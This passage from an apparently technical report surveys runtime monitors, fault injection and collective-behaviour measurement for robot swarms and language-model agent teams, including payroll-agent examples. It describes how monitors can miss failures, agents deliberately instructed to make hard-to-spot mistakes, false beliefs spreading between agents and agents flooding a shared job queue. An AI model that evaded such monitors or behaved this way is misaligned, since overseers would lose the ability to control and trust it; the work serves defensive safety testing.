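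A monitor for the group could have raised the alarm earlier. Fifteen seconds after the first take-off, 45 drones were out of position, and another 78 followed over the next 30 seconds. The system classed this error as informational, and the pilot was to intervene only if a drone continued to drift. A rule to abort once 5% of the drones were out of position would have triggered roughly half a minute before the drones began to move out over the water. The operator would still have needed a tested way to bring 500 drones down together.

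*Building Safer Collectives of Autonomous Robots with Secure Runtime Assurance*, a white paper from the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, warns that conventional runtime assurance protects individual machines and may fail to protect fleets. The Melbourne accident supports that warning. The institute also suggests that machine learning could have reduced the risk by detecting anomalies better. But a simple alert might have been enough, since the control computer already displayed the wind speed. The pilot did not know this, and the software had no alarm for it.

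### Predicting unsafe states with ProbGuard

Language-model agents have no braking distance, so a monitor needs another way to judge how close an agent is to trouble. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues (2026), in *ProbGuard*, estimate this from records of earlier runs. Their monitor works as follows:

1. An expert chooses yes-or-no facts that matter for safety. For a household agent that cooks, these are whether the stove is on, whether the agent is in the kitchen, and whether it has been away for longer than a set time.
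2. Each combination of answers becomes a state, so three facts give at most eight states.
3. A program counts how often earlier runs went from one state to another. In one example, the agent turned on the stove in 31 of 184 steps that began with the stove off and the agent in the kitchen, or 16.85%. The result is a Markov chain, the kind of model Giampapa's analysts used for mine-clearing robots.
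4. During a new run, the monitor computes the probability that the agent will never reach an unsafe state from its current one.
5. If that probability falls below a threshold, the monitor halts the agent, or adds a warning to its prompt and lets it reconsider.

In simulated household tasks with the language model GPT-4o-mini, the results depended heavily on the threshold and the response:

| Response | Threshold | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
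|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | none | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Halt | 0.3 | 29.2% | 49.0% |
| Halt | 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Halt | 0.7 | 5.2% | 20.3% |
| Halt | 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| Warn | 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% |

In every 100 runs, the strictest halting rule prevented 38 unsafe runs but also prevented 49 tasks from being completed. The agent then finished only one task in ten, which few people would accept. Warning the agent at a threshold of 0.9 led to fewer unsafe runs and more completed tasks than halting it at 0.5. With the warning, one run in seven was still unsafe, and the agent can ignore the warning. This version lacks the trusted backup that a Simplex system switches to when the main controller becomes unsafe.

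Wang and colleagues also tested the monitor on Apollo, a self-driving system that does not use a language model. At a threshold of 0.3, the monitor raised no alarms on safe runs. In seven scenarios that ended in a violation, it gave between 0.01 and 15.84 seconds of warning, and less than a second in three of them. For comparison, the drones in the head-on example need 2.2 seconds to stop, and the monitor takes about 0.1 seconds to compute its answer. The longest warning, 38.66 seconds, came at a threshold of 0.7, where the monitor also raised an alarm on every safe scenario.

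The probabilities are rough because the researchers used 30 recorded runs per scenario. By their own analysis, 95% confidence that an estimate was within 0.1 of the true value required between 185 and 1,016 runs for the driving models and at least 530 for the household models. The chain also ignores anything an agent read earlier in the run, unless one of the chosen facts records it.

ProbGuard's tests covered single agents. If each of the twelve payroll agents could be in one of eight states, the group would have almost 69 billion joint states. Counter abstraction reduces this to 50,388, but it treats an agent that tests changes and one that merges them as interchangeable. It would be more practical to track chosen facts about the group, such as whether an untested change is waiting to be merged or whether any agent has used an unapproved channel. Five such yes-or-no facts give at most 32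 states, few enough to learn from a reasonable number of runs. However, the model can't predict a failure that depends on a fact the expert left out, and emergent behaviour will sometimes produce such failures.

### Three layers, and authority that can lapse

A single monitor may also be checking at the wrong time. Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, use the example of a care-home robot. Before it moves, a program can check that its plan respects the residents' rest hours. Only after it has sensed its surroundings can a program tell that one of the rooms is closed for a clinical procedure. Someone may then step into the corridor while the robot is moving. Bensalem and colleagues want a separate layer for each of these checks, with a measured probability that the layer does its job. If the three probabilities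 are p₁, p₂ and p₃, then:

probability that the whole system is safe ≥ p₁ + p₂ + p₃ − 2

If three layers each have a 99% chance of working, the chance that all three work is at least 97%. If each has a 95% chance, it is at least 85%. These bounds hold even if the layers tend to fail together.

The argument is convincing about timing but weaker on the need for three separate layers. Bensalem and colleagues accept that a single component could reproduce the three stages, but argue that each stage would then be harder to measure and audit. They have not tested the design. No one can yet estimate the three probabilities reliably, because each step of an agent's run depends on earlier ones and ordinary sampling statistics don't apply. A company would also have to measure them again whenever it changed the model.

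The design covers one agent. For groups, Bensalem and colleagues propose adding a layer that traces each instruction an agent receives back to a verified person. They consider this the most urgent extension once the open problems for single agents are solved. The layer would help when an agent follows a bad instruction from another agent, but not when agents jam while following legitimate instructions.

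*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) sets out a research agenda that uses Simplex to control vehicles and robots containing large AI models. A model may propose any action, but however capable it is, it keeps the authority to act only while the system meets its safety conditions. A monitor can block or change a single unsafe action, and a simpler controller takes over if the conditions as a whole no longer hold.

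This fits software agents well, because a company can let an agent draft a payment without letting it send one. The agenda's warnings apply too. A monitor can check only what the system exposes to it. Some properties depend on future events or hidden information, so a monitor can't check them in time. And a threshold tuned on test data, such as ProbGuard's 0.3, is not a guarantee. Zheng and colleagues write about physical systems and report no experiments on groups of software agents.

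### State, backup and safe stop in software

For the payroll team, the measurable state consists of facts a program can read directly, such as which software version is running, which changes have passed the tests, who has permission to merge, and how much money is waiting to be paid out. An agent's written reasoning may give useful hints, but unlike the distance between two drones, it is not a measurement.

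A monitor's safety margin can be measured in time instead of distance. Suppose the bank collects a batch of a company's salary payments at 5 p.m. If checking the batch takes 10 minutes and cancelling it takes 20, the monitor must start by 4.30 p.m. If the agents instead send payments one at a time, at 50 a minute, and the monitor needs two minutes to detect a fault and stop them, about 100 wrong payments will go out first. The company can reduce that number by slowing the payments down, or it can hold each payment for more than two minutes so that the monitor can act before any money leaves.

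The trusted backup should be simple enough to check, such as a program that blocks new merges and restores the last version of the software that passed the tests. But it has to work from whatever state the agents have left. If they have already converted the database to a new format, the old version may not be able to read it, which would leave the company without a backup. Before allowing the conversion, the monitor should therefore check that restoring the old version would still work afterwards, just as it would check that a drone can still stop.

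Stopping agents can also do harm. If the monitor halts an agent halfway through a transfer, the money may have left one account without being recorded in the other. On payday, halting the whole team could leave 5,000 people unpaid. To stop safely, an agent might finish the transfer in progress, start no others and hand the remaining payments to staff. The order in which agents stop matters too. If the monitor stops the testers before the agent that merges changes, that agent may keep merging them untested.

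Some decisions need judgement that a simple program lacks. For example, an agent with permission to delete old files may be about to delete a company's only usable backups. In *Semantic Quorum Assurance*, He and Yu (2026) send such proposals to a panel of AI checkers that can read information about the system but not change anything. A separate program carries out only what the panel approves. In tests based on 500 scenarios, the rate of unsafe approvals fell from 18.5% with a single checker to 0.3% with the panel, and the median delay was between 1.45 and 4.12 seconds, depending on risk. The safety figures exclude ambiguous scenarios, where checkers may be least reliable.

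The benefit depends on the checkers making different mistakes. Suppose three checkers each miss 18.5% of unsafe changes, and a change goes ahead only if all three approve it. About 0.6% of unsafe changes will get through if the checkers' mistakes are independent, but 18.5% will if they always make the same mistakes. He and Yu therefore require a mix of models and roles on the panel. Such a panel could decide whether an action goes ahead, but it can't serve as a Simplex backup, because nobody has proved that its members will behave safely.

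### What a group-level monitor would need to observe

Even a perfect monitor on each payroll agent would miss hazards that come from the agents together. If each of the twelve may move up to $10,000 a day, the group can move $120,000 without any agent exceeding its limit. A monitor for the group would need records of:

- which agents are running, including any that other agents have started
- every place where one agent can write and another can read
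- the order of all the agents' actions, on a common clock
- group totals, such as money committed, the load on each shared service and the number of agents waiting for one another

The record of which agent is waiting for which would reveal a deadlock. If a writer is waiting for a review, the reviewer for test results, and the tester for a corrected version from the writer, each agent appears to be waiting normally, but none of them can proceed. A program can detect this loop from the task board and report it to a person.

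The monitor's response has to cover whatever the agents share. If the monitor pauses an agent that has left a faulty instruction on the task board, the other agents can still follow that instruction. The monitor should freeze the board, save a copy and then pause the agents that have read the instruction. Identifying those agents requires a record of what each agent has read, which many companies don't keep.

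A whole group of software agents is easier to monitor than an airborne swarm, because a company can route every important action through a few gateways and check it there without directing the agents' work. The company then has to decide what the gateways do if the monitor fails. Blocking every action would stop salaries if the fault fell on payday, and allowing every action would leave the agents unchecked. The company could block payments and code merges but still let agents read and draft, and keep a manual procedure for salaries that can't wait.

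## Fault injection and the spread of failure

A monitor has to deal with whatever a group does after one of its members fails. Fault injection lets testers find out what that is before the group goes into service, by deliberately making some agents fail or misbehave. A trial usually goes like this:

1. Choose a fault, such as a dead motor or a lost message.
2. Choose which agents will have it, how many, and when it starts.
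3. Run the mission without the fault.
4. Run the same mission again from the same starting positions, and introduce the fault.
5. Compare the two runs. The usual measures are whether the mission succeeded, how many other agents the fault affected, and how long the group took to recover.

Jha (2026), in *Decentralized Artificial Intelligence through Controlled Emergence (DICE)*, lists similar measures for a DARPA programme on teams of AI agents.

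Matching runs of the same mission with and without a fault shows more than comparing totals. Suppose a swarm completes 90 of 100 missions without a fault, and 70 of the same missions when one drone has a dead motor. The pairs might show that 22 successes became failures and two failures became successes. The totals alone would not show the two missions that succeeded only with the fault.

In a simulator, testers can reuse the same random numbers, so the fault is the only difference between a run with it and a run without it. They usually can't do this with real robots or language-model agents, so some pairs of runs will differ by chance. Testers can estimate how many by running each fault-free mission twice. If 10% of successful missions fail when repeated unchanged, a fault that turns 12% of successes into failures has had little effect.

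### Agents that stop, half-work or mislead

An agent can fail by stopping completely, or it can fail partly and still do some of its job, like a drone that can't move but keeps broadcasting its position. An agent with a Byzantine fault sends false information, and may send different information to different agents. The name comes from a puzzle about Byzantine generals, some of them traitors, who have to agree on a plan by messenger. A Byzantine fault can also be accidental, as when a drone reports the wrong position because its GPS receiver is faulty.

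Engineers often call swarms robust because their members are replaceable. Winfield and Nembrini, in *Safety in Numbers*, pointed out that researchers seldom supported this claim with experiments or theory. The claim is most plausible when an agent stops working completely, because the others can take over its work. A partly failed agent can do more damage because the others still react to it.

### Robots that hold back the swarm

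Bjerknes and Winfield, in *On Fault Tolerance and Scalability of Swarm Robotic Systems*, tested the claim with ten small robots that move as a group towards an infrared beacon. Each robot can detect whether the beacon's light reaches it or is blocked by another robot, but it cannot sense the beacon's direction. Lit robots keep slightly farther from their neighbours than shaded ones do, which makes the group drift towards the beacon. To stay together, each robot also turns towards its neighbours' infrared flashes if it has not had to avoid another robot for 2.5 seconds.

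A robot that loses all power becomes an obstacle, and the others go round it. If only its motors fail, it keeps flashing, so the others keep turning back towards it and it anchors the swarm. When a robot's infrared sensors failed, the swarm slowed, but every robot still reached the beacon.

Bjerknes and Winfield measured how long the swarm took to leave the failed robots behind, with ten runs for each case:

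| Fault | Average time to get clear |
|---|---|
| None (time to pass a point at normal speed) | 328 s |
| One robot without power | 387 s |
| Two robots without power | 453 s |
| One robot with dead motors | 879 s |
| Two robots with dead motors | 1,279 s in six runs; the swarm broke down in the other four |

Even in the six successful runs with two dead-motor robots, as many as three healthy robots stayed behind with them.

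The researchers then estimated how reliable larger swarms would be. They treated the swarm as a system that works as long as at least k of its N robots work:

reliability = sum, for i from k to N, of [N! ÷ (i! × (N − i)!)] × pⁱ × (1 − p)^(N − i)

Here p = e^(−t/M) is the chance that a robot is still working after time t, and M is the average time before a robot fails. They set M at eight hours, based on another team's records of 13 robots. They also assumed that a swarm can cope with up to 10% of its robots failing, so k is 90% of N.

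For t, they used the time the swarm needs to get clear of one robot with dead motors. Larger swarms take longer because they are wider and move more slowly. The swarm's width grows with the square root of N and its speed falls by the same factor, so the time grows in proportion to N, at 87.9 seconds per robot. The formula then gives:

| Robots | Time to get clear | Chance that a given robot fails in that time | Reliability |
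|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 15 min | 3% | 0.97 |
| 20 | 29 min | 6% | 0.89 |
| 40 | 59 min | 11% | 0.51 |
| 80 | 117 min | 22% | 0.005 |

Beyond a certain swarm size, robots fail faster than the swarm can move away from those that have already failed. If the robots last 24 hours on average instead of eight, the largest swarm with a reliability of about 0.9 grows from 20 robots to 70.

The exact limits are uncertain because the trials used only ten robots and the model treats every failure as a dead motor, the worst case. Bjerknes and Winfield acknowledge that larger swarms may not tolerate 10% failures. A swarm whose members don't turn back towards each other might have no such limit. But the trials show that robustness is not automatic, and *Anticipating Degradation* (2025) still cites this kind of failure as a reason to build fault tolerance into swarms. This is difficult partly because a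 robot has to recognise that its neighbour has failed, and a failed neighbour that is still flashing looks healthy.

### Finding which drones depended on which

Matched runs can also show what influenced each drone. Jung, Ahad and colleagues, in *SWARMFLAWFINDER*, put an outside drone near a simulated swarm to disturb it without touching it. Their program then repeats the mission several times, each time leaving out one thing, such as the outside drone, an obstacle or a member of the swarm. It measures how far each remaining drone ends up from its position in the original run:

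influence of one object = change in position without it ÷ sum of the changes for all objects

Suppose a drone would have been 6 metres from its actual position without its leader and 2 metres from it without the obstacle, and that removing any other object would not have moved it. The leader then has 75% of the influence on that drone and the obstacle 25%. The program records these shares throughout the mission and uses them in an adaptive search. If the shares resemble those from an earlier test, the program makes a large change to the next test. Otherwise, it explores similar tests.

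The program ran for 24 hours on each of four published algorithms, with between four and 15 drones. A mission counted as a failure if it took more than about twice its normal time or if a drone in the swarm crashed into anything other than the outside drone. Jung and colleagues found 42 flaws. The algorithms' developers confirmed all of them, along with 34 of the proposed fixes.

A flaw in one search swarm's algorithm contradicts the idea that members are replaceable. The drones bid for tasks, but the algorithm did not exclude crashed drones from the bidding, so it could assign a task to one of them and wait forever for the result. The fix took ten lines of code. In another algorithm, two fixes worked separately but conflicted when combined, and the team had to adjust both. Testers should therefore repeat the trials after every repair.

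The method can miss an influence that has a backup. If two neighbours both warn a drone about an obstacle, removing either one does not change its response, so neither appears to matter. Testers would have to remove both at once to see the effect.

### Faulty members in language-model teams

Fault injection may transfer to language-model agents better than methods that need a description of each agent's rules, because testers can change an agent's inputs and outputs without knowing how it works inside. *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) describes software that injects faults into messages between agents, calls to tools and calls to the language model. It can drop a message or make a tool time out, and it records faulty and normal runs in the same format so that testers can compare them.

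Testers still need a definition of success. *FLARE* (2026), which describes another method for testing such teams, notes that developers scatter the description of what each agent should do across prompts, code comments and settings files.

Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) tested six existing systems, running on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, by putting one faulty agent into each (*On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*). They either rewrote the agent's instructions so that it made subtle mistakes or inserted mistakes into its messages. The average score fell by 23.7 points out of 100 in chain teams, where each agent passes its work to the next. It fell by 10.5 points in flat teams, where agents discuss the work as equals, and by 5.5 in hierarchical teams, where a higher-level agent compares the others' answers. The paper's conclusion gives larger drops for hierarchical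 teams, 12.1% and 9.2% for the two methods, so the ranking of the team structures is more reliable than the exact figures.

Much of the damage was reversible. One chain team solved 76.2% of its programming problems without a fault and 43.3% with a faulty coder. When the researchers told every agent to challenge the others' work and added an inspector to correct messages, the team solved 75.0%, recovering 96.4% of the loss. In a few cases, inserted mistakes improved the results, because the agent that spotted the inserted mistake asked for a correction and the team fixed an older mistake as well.

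Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) got a different ranking in *When Messages Go Wrong*. They disrupted messages in teams working on 100 tasks, such as web administration and software repair, and introduced 15,882 faults. Flat teams succeeded in 53.0% of the disrupted runs, chain teams in 3.3% and hierarchical teams in 3.2%.

The two experiments use the same labels for different designs. In Zhou and colleagues' hierarchical team, a supervisor sends work to a single worker and has no other answer to compare with the worker's. Their flat team is a chain with a second route that carries the worker's evidence straight to the agent that makes the final decision. The second route raised the success rate by about 66 percentage points when the team lost a message containing that evidence, but by less than one point when the fault came before the two routes divided. A company choosing a structure should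 therefore check which information has a second route, rather than rely on the structure's label.

The overall figures also depend on the mix of faults. Five of the six types in the main experiment affected the evidence message, which the second route protects. A run could also count as a failure if the answer was right but the required evidence was missing. With a different mix of faults, the flat team's advantage could be much smaller.

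Changing the structure to the flat design rescued between 19.3% and 27.0% of failed runs, while changing the language model rescued between 0.2% and 4.5%.

Of the 8,335 failures with complete records, 20.7% produced no immediate sign of trouble. The share was 76.2% when part of a message was missing and zero when the whole evidence message was missing. A partial message has the same effect as the robot that still flashes, because the other agents carry on as if everything were working. In a smaller recovery experiment, resending messages and suppressing duplicates fixed 67.9% of the failures. Checking the evidence and fetching it again fixed only the other 32.1%. Fetching fresh evidence failed when the same fault affected every route to it.

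### False information and misplaced trust

A second agent, like a second AI checker, is little help if it starts from the same mistake as the first. In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested six kinds of agent team, running on three Qwen models, on questions that required facts from several documents. Giving false information to one agent lowered average accuracy by about 2 to 4 percentage points, while giving it to every agent that read the shared input lowered accuracy by 16 to 27 points.

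The same researchers also tested ways to find an agent that they had disabled. Choosing the agent whose output changed most was right 43% of the time. Their method, which first subtracts the change that each agent probably inherited from the agents before it, was right 77% of the time. In a separate repair test, restoring the original instructions of one agent chosen by this method raised accuracy from 17% to about 31%, close to the healthy team's 32%.

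False information can also start with one agent and spread because the others trust it. Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, gave the first agent in a team an outdated notice about where some data was stored. In five of the six systems they tested, including some with a reviewer, every agent ended up relying on the notice.

They model the spread much like an infection. If m agents repeat a false claim to another agent, the chance that it accepts the claim in the next round is:

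1 − (1 − β)^m

β is the chance that an agent accepts a claim from one other agent. In teams where everyone talks to everyone, the estimated β is 0.37, so the chance of acceptance is 37% when one agent repeats the claim and 75% when three do. But the three may all have copied it from the same place, in which case their agreement adds no evidence. An agent that could trace each claim to its origin could count the three as one source.

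How far a fault spreads also depends on where it starts. In two systems with a central supervisor, a false claim from the supervisor reached every agent, while one from a worker reached 9.7% of the agents in one system and 15.9% in the other. Hierarchical teams did well in Huang and colleagues' experiment, but the faulty agent in those teams was always a worker, whose mistakes a supervisor can catch, so the result may not hold when the supervisor is faulty.

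In the July 2026 incident, the agents' false belief about the scorer spread to newcomers in a similar way, and nobody had injected it.

A classical result is that a group exchanging ordinary unsigned messages can guarantee agreement only if fewer than a third of its members have Byzantine faults, so a group of seven can tolerate two. Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System*, report that groups of seven language-model agents with six faulty members often reached the right answer on 70% to 90% of mathematics questions.

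However, the "faulty" agents in that test were weaker models giving their own answers. Before any discussion, between 63% and 71% of all answers were right. If the six had all sent false answers, at most one answer in seven, or 14%, could have been right. Each task also had only ten questions. The experiment shows that a group can benefit from discussion with weaker members, but it does not test the classical limit.

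### Agents stuck in loops

An agent can also keep working without making progress. *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents* (Yu, Carroll and Bentley, 2026) counts an agent as stuck if it makes the same tool call at least three times in a row. In one harmless task, an agent had to calculate the average profit from a file. It found the right answer early, then kept reading the file and repeating the calculation until it reached the ten-turn limit. The study used four tasks. Its models, such as GPT-4o, are now well behind the best, so current agents may get stuck less often.

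The experiment tested single agents, and its rule could miss a loop between two of them. For example, a tester might keep rejecting a change because its test tool returns an old result, while the writer keeps making small edits in response. Neither makes the same call three times in a row, but the change never passes. A monitor could instead look for repeated rejections with the same test result. To test this, the payroll company could deliberately make the test tool return an old result, then measure how long the team takes to notice and how much it spends before then. The company should set the threshold carefully, because an agent that repeatedly checks whether a long job has finished is behaving normally.

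### Whether injected faults resemble real ones

The main objection to these experiments is that an agent told to act faulty may not fail as a real one would. Huang and colleagues found some support for this. GPT-3.5 agents told to act faulty sometimes went back to doing the job properly when other agents asked for corrections, and sometimes made no mistakes because their instructions also told them to make the mistakes hard to spot. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that injected faults can be artificial, and checked that their message faults matched the effects of known network problems.

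The objection that injected faults differ from real ones is weakest for agents that stop and messages that get lost. The receiving agent gets nothing in either case, so the cause hardly matters. The objection is much stronger for bad judgement, because a real mistake may come with a convincing explanation, and several agents running on the same model may make it together. An experiment with one deliberately faulty agent would then make the team look safer than it is.

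Testers can reduce the problem by using real mistakes. The payroll company could save faulty changes from its agents' past work and insert each one into a new job at the point where it first occurred. It could also give the same mistake to one agent, then to several. The collection would include only mistakes that somebody had noticed, so the company should add new ones as reviewers find them.

Testing three faults in each of the twelve agents, with 20 jobs for each combination, would take 720 runs. At $20 a run, that would cost $14,400, plus $400 to run the 20 jobs once without faults. Testing every pair of agents with the same three faults would cost another $79,200. The company could start with the agent that merges changes and any agent that instructs the others, since their mistakes reach the most people and machines. It could test pairs only where two agents check the same work.

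## Measuring the collective behaviour of language-model agents

Fault injection shows how a group copes when a member fails. Testers also need to measure how the group behaves without injected faults, and whether its agents are coordinating. Agents that aren't coordinating can still appear to be in the team's results, either because each is good at its job or because they run on the same model and so act alike.

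### Good work, similar work and coordination

*Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment that shows how easily a difference in instructions can be mistaken for a benefit of collaboration. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, set 45 agents to look for security flaws in 15 open-source programs. The agents shared a forum and reviewed each other's findings. They found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens, while agents working independently found 21 using 6.5 million. The team found about three times as many flaws per token, but Anthropic had told the independent agents to search only the core code, and about half of the team's flaws were elsewhere. Within the core code, the two methods needed a similar number of tokens per flaw. A fairer test would let the independent agents search the same code as the team.

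Agents can also appear coordinated just because they are similar. In another Anthropic experiment, 30 agents started work at the same time, and 18 of them gave their copy of the code the same name, "mvp-game-loop". They made the same choice because they had the same model and the same task.

Such similarity can cause harm even when the agents haven't planned it. Anthropic asked agents to manage jobs on a system with limited capacity and gave them no other way to coordinate. The agents flooded the system with automatic requests. In one run, it received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs.

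A tester can separate these explanations by running the same work in different ways. The payroll company could give one set of jobs to:

- its twelve agents, working as usual
- twelve agents with the same total budget that cannot see each other's work
- one agent with the same total budget and all the information

If the usual team does better than the isolated agents, working together helps. Dividing the work hurts performance more than it helps when the single agent does better than the team.

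Anthropic compared groups with a single agent on "hidden profile" tasks, in which four agents choose between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts that all four know favour the wrong option, while facts known to only one agent favour the right one. A single agent with all the facts was almost always right. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time, but groups using other models did so only 17% to 36% of the time, less often than if they had guessed. Since single agents could solve the problem, the groups must have failed to share the decisive facts or to give them enough weight.

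Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison in *Worse Together*, using four simulated everyday settings, including a shared budget and a group food order. In all four, the group did worse when each user had their own agent than when one agent served everyone. A team leader and clear priorities helped agents that shared a budget. For food orders, blocking agents from ordering until they had read their messages fixed more failed orders than rerunning them unchanged.

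One number is rarely enough to describe how a team works. Anthropic had groups of 10 to 80 agents build a computer game for 12 hours, and measured what share of proposed code changes each group merged and how much of the code in an agent's files came from other agents. With the older models Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, larger groups merged a much smaller share of their changes. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview groups merged most of theirs, but largely because each agent kept to its own files, so someone who tracked merges alone would have wrongly concluded that Opus 4.8 agents coordinated well. Only Sonnet 5 groups both shared code and merged most of their changes. The games were bad in every case, so neither measure is much use for judging the quality of the product.

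### An information-theoretic test

Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, looks for coordination in the agents' actions instead of their results. The test uses information theory, which measures in bits how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, describe three kinds of information that agents' behaviour can carry about an outcome:

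- Unique information comes from one agent only.
- Redundant information is available from any of several agents. Perfect copies that always act alike provide only this kind.
- Synergistic information is available only from several agents taken together.

Suppose two agents each toss a fair coin, and the group succeeds if the results differ. One result alone gives no information about whether the group succeeded, but the two together determine it, so they carry one bit of synergistic information. If the second agent instead copied the first agent's result and the group succeeded on heads, either result alone would determine success, and the information would be redundant.

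In Riedl's experiment, ten agents each name a whole number, and the numbers must add up to a hidden target. The agents cannot communicate and do not know how many others are playing. After each round they learn only whether the total was too high or too low. Suppose the target is 43 and everyone says 5. The total is 50, so everyone drops to 4, and the total becomes 40. If they all keep reacting the same way, they will alternate between 50 and 40 forever. They can reach 43 only if they choose different numbers from one another, for instance if three say 5 and seven say 4.

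One of Riedl's measures is:

score = I(group's error now; group's error next round) − sum over all agents of I(agent's number now; group's error next round)

Here I(a; b) is the information, in bits, that a gives about b. A positive score means that the group's error gives more information about the next error than the sum of what the agents' contributions give separately. The score can miss coordination when agents also carry redundant information. If ten agents all carry the same 0.2 bits, the formula subtracts 2 bits, although together they provide only 0.2. Riedl therefore also measured pairs and groups of three. A complete breakdown would be better, but Riedl and Rosas note that it becomes impractical with six or more agents.

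Riedl then shuffled the records to see which patterns were real. Shuffling which agent gave which number removes any lasting roles. Shifting the agents' records in time relative to each other preserves each agent's own habits but breaks the connection between agents. If the real score is higher than nearly all the scores from the shuffled records, chance is an unlikely explanation. A company could run the same test on its own agents' logs if the logs share a common clock.

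The main experiment used 600 groups running on GPT-4.1. A third received only the rules, a third also received personas with a name, job and personality, and the rest received personas and an instruction to think about what other agents might do. With the results pooled, Riedl found signs of synergy under all three sets of instructions. Individually, only about 3.5% of groups passed the usual 5% significance threshold on the score above, fewer than the roughly 5% that would pass by chance if no group coordinated. The test can therefore detect coordination across many groups, but on this evidence it cannot show whether a particular company's team of agents coordinates.

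The instructions changed how the groups behaved. Agents with personas took on more stable roles, such as regularly naming lower numbers than the others. The members' numbers reliably helped to predict the group's next error only in groups told to think about other agents. Yet the three kinds of group solved the puzzle about equally often. Neither synergy nor redundancy alone predicted success, but groups with more of both did better. This makes sense, because the agents need a common aim as well as different contributions.

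Riedl tested only one kind of task, and the results also depend on choices the theory does not specify, such as the time interval and the outcome to predict. Riedl and Rosas propose calling a system's behaviour emergent only if it carries synergistic information about outcomes that matter to the task. This definition is too narrow for safety testing, because agents that flood a job queue by all doing the same thing may carry mostly redundant information, and a tester who looked only for synergy could miss them.

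### Hundreds of strategies in social dilemmas

Harm from many agents doing the same thing is the subject of Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*. They study social dilemmas, in which each player gains by acting selfishly but everyone loses if all do. They use three games, each lasting 20 rounds:

- In the public goods game, each player keeps one unit or contributes it. The game doubles the contributions and divides them equally among all the players.
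- In the collective risk game, every player receives two units if at least half the group contributes. Players who don't contribute also keep one unit.
- In the common pool game, players harvest a shared stock, such as a forest. If everyone shows restraint, they take half and the stock grows back. If everyone takes the maximum in the same round, nothing is left to grow.

Players know how many others cooperated in the previous round, but not which ones, and they cannot communicate.

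The language models write programs to play the games instead of playing themselves. A model receives the rules and a word describing the attitude it should take, which is either collective ("altruistic", "benevolent", "collective" or "prosocial") or selfish ("individualistic", "opportunistic", "self-interested" or "selfish"). It writes a strategy in plain language and then turns it into a short program. Willis and colleagues collected 512 programs for each combination of three models, two attitudes and three games, or 9,216 in total.

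They first took a "behavioural fingerprint" of each program. They ran it against every possible record of how many of its three opponents cooperated in a seven-round game. There are 5,461 such records, and they repeated each one 30 times. The average cooperation rates were:

| Model | Attitude | Public goods | Collective risk | Common pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Collective | 68% | 79% | 51% |
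| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Selfish | 8% | 19% | 28% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | Collective | 39% | 70% | 33% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | Selfish | 14% | 22% | 12% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | Collective | 67% | 91% | 67% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | Selfish | 9% | 24% | 15% |

The models distinguished between the attitudes, but the exact wording affected the programs they wrote. In the common pool game, all three models' programs for the word "collective" were closer to their selfish programs than to their programs for the other three words describing a collective attitude. A user who asks for a "collective" strategy could therefore get one that behaves more like a selfish one.

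Willis and colleagues then mixed each model's collective and selfish programs in groups of 4, 16, 64 and 256. They measured welfare, the total payoff of all the players, on a scale from the lowest possible total (0%) to the highest (100%). In the public goods game, Gemini's programs did well even when all of them were selfish, while welfare in Claude and GPT groups collapsed when only about 40% of the programs were collective. A tester would not have expected such a large difference from the averages in the table. Willis and colleagues think the main reason was that Gemini's selfish programs cooperated more often in the opening round. Every later round depends on that first move, but an average over every possible record gives it little weight.

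Group size also affected welfare. In the common pool game, Gemini groups of four did well with any mix of programs, but in groups of 64, even a group made up entirely of collective programs reached only 50% of the welfare scale. Testing only groups of four would have missed this problem.

The collective risk game has a different weakness, because further contributions are wasted once half the group has contributed. Claude groups achieved high welfare when about 40% of their programs were collective, GPT groups at about 45% and Gemini groups at about 50%. Adding more collective programs lowered welfare.

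The last analysis, called cultural evolution, simulates users who copy whatever works for others. Each of 512 users starts with one of the models and one of the attitudes. In every generation, each user's program plays four games, in groups of either 4 or 64. The user then compares payoffs with another user chosen at random and copies that user's model and attitude with this probability:

1 ÷ (1 + e^(own payoff − other's payoff))

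Payoffs run from 0 to 1, so the probability is 50% when the two are equal and at most 73%. That is mild pressure in any one generation, but each simulation ran for 2,000 generations, with a few random changes of model or attitude along the way. Averaged over 100 simulations, the final results were:

| Game | Welfare, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 64 | Collective users, groups of 4 | Collective users, groups of 64 |
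|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 65% | 4% | 40% | 11% |
| Collective risk | 57% | 23% | 18% | 9% |
| Common pool | 91% | 15% | 56% | 19% |

The 23% score in the collective risk game does not indicate cooperation, even though it is higher than the 4% for public goods. A group of 64 in which nobody ever contributed would score about 24%, because the worst outcome in that game is for contributors to fall one short of the threshold, where they lose their contributions and get nothing in return.

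Part of the effect of group size comes from the games themselves. In the public goods game, a player who contributes one unit gets half a unit back in a group of 4, but only about 0.03 in a group of 64. Contributing is therefore less rewarding in the larger group, whichever model wrote the strategy. Willis and colleagues point to another cause. Small groups sometimes consist entirely of collective users, who then do so well that others copy them, and this hardly ever happens in a group of 64.

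The figures changed when the researchers varied how strongly users responded to payoffs, but larger groups still carried the greater risk. Willis and colleagues present the results as a warning rather than a forecast, since real users may stay with a supplier out of habit or because switching is expensive.

### What a fixed strategy leaves out

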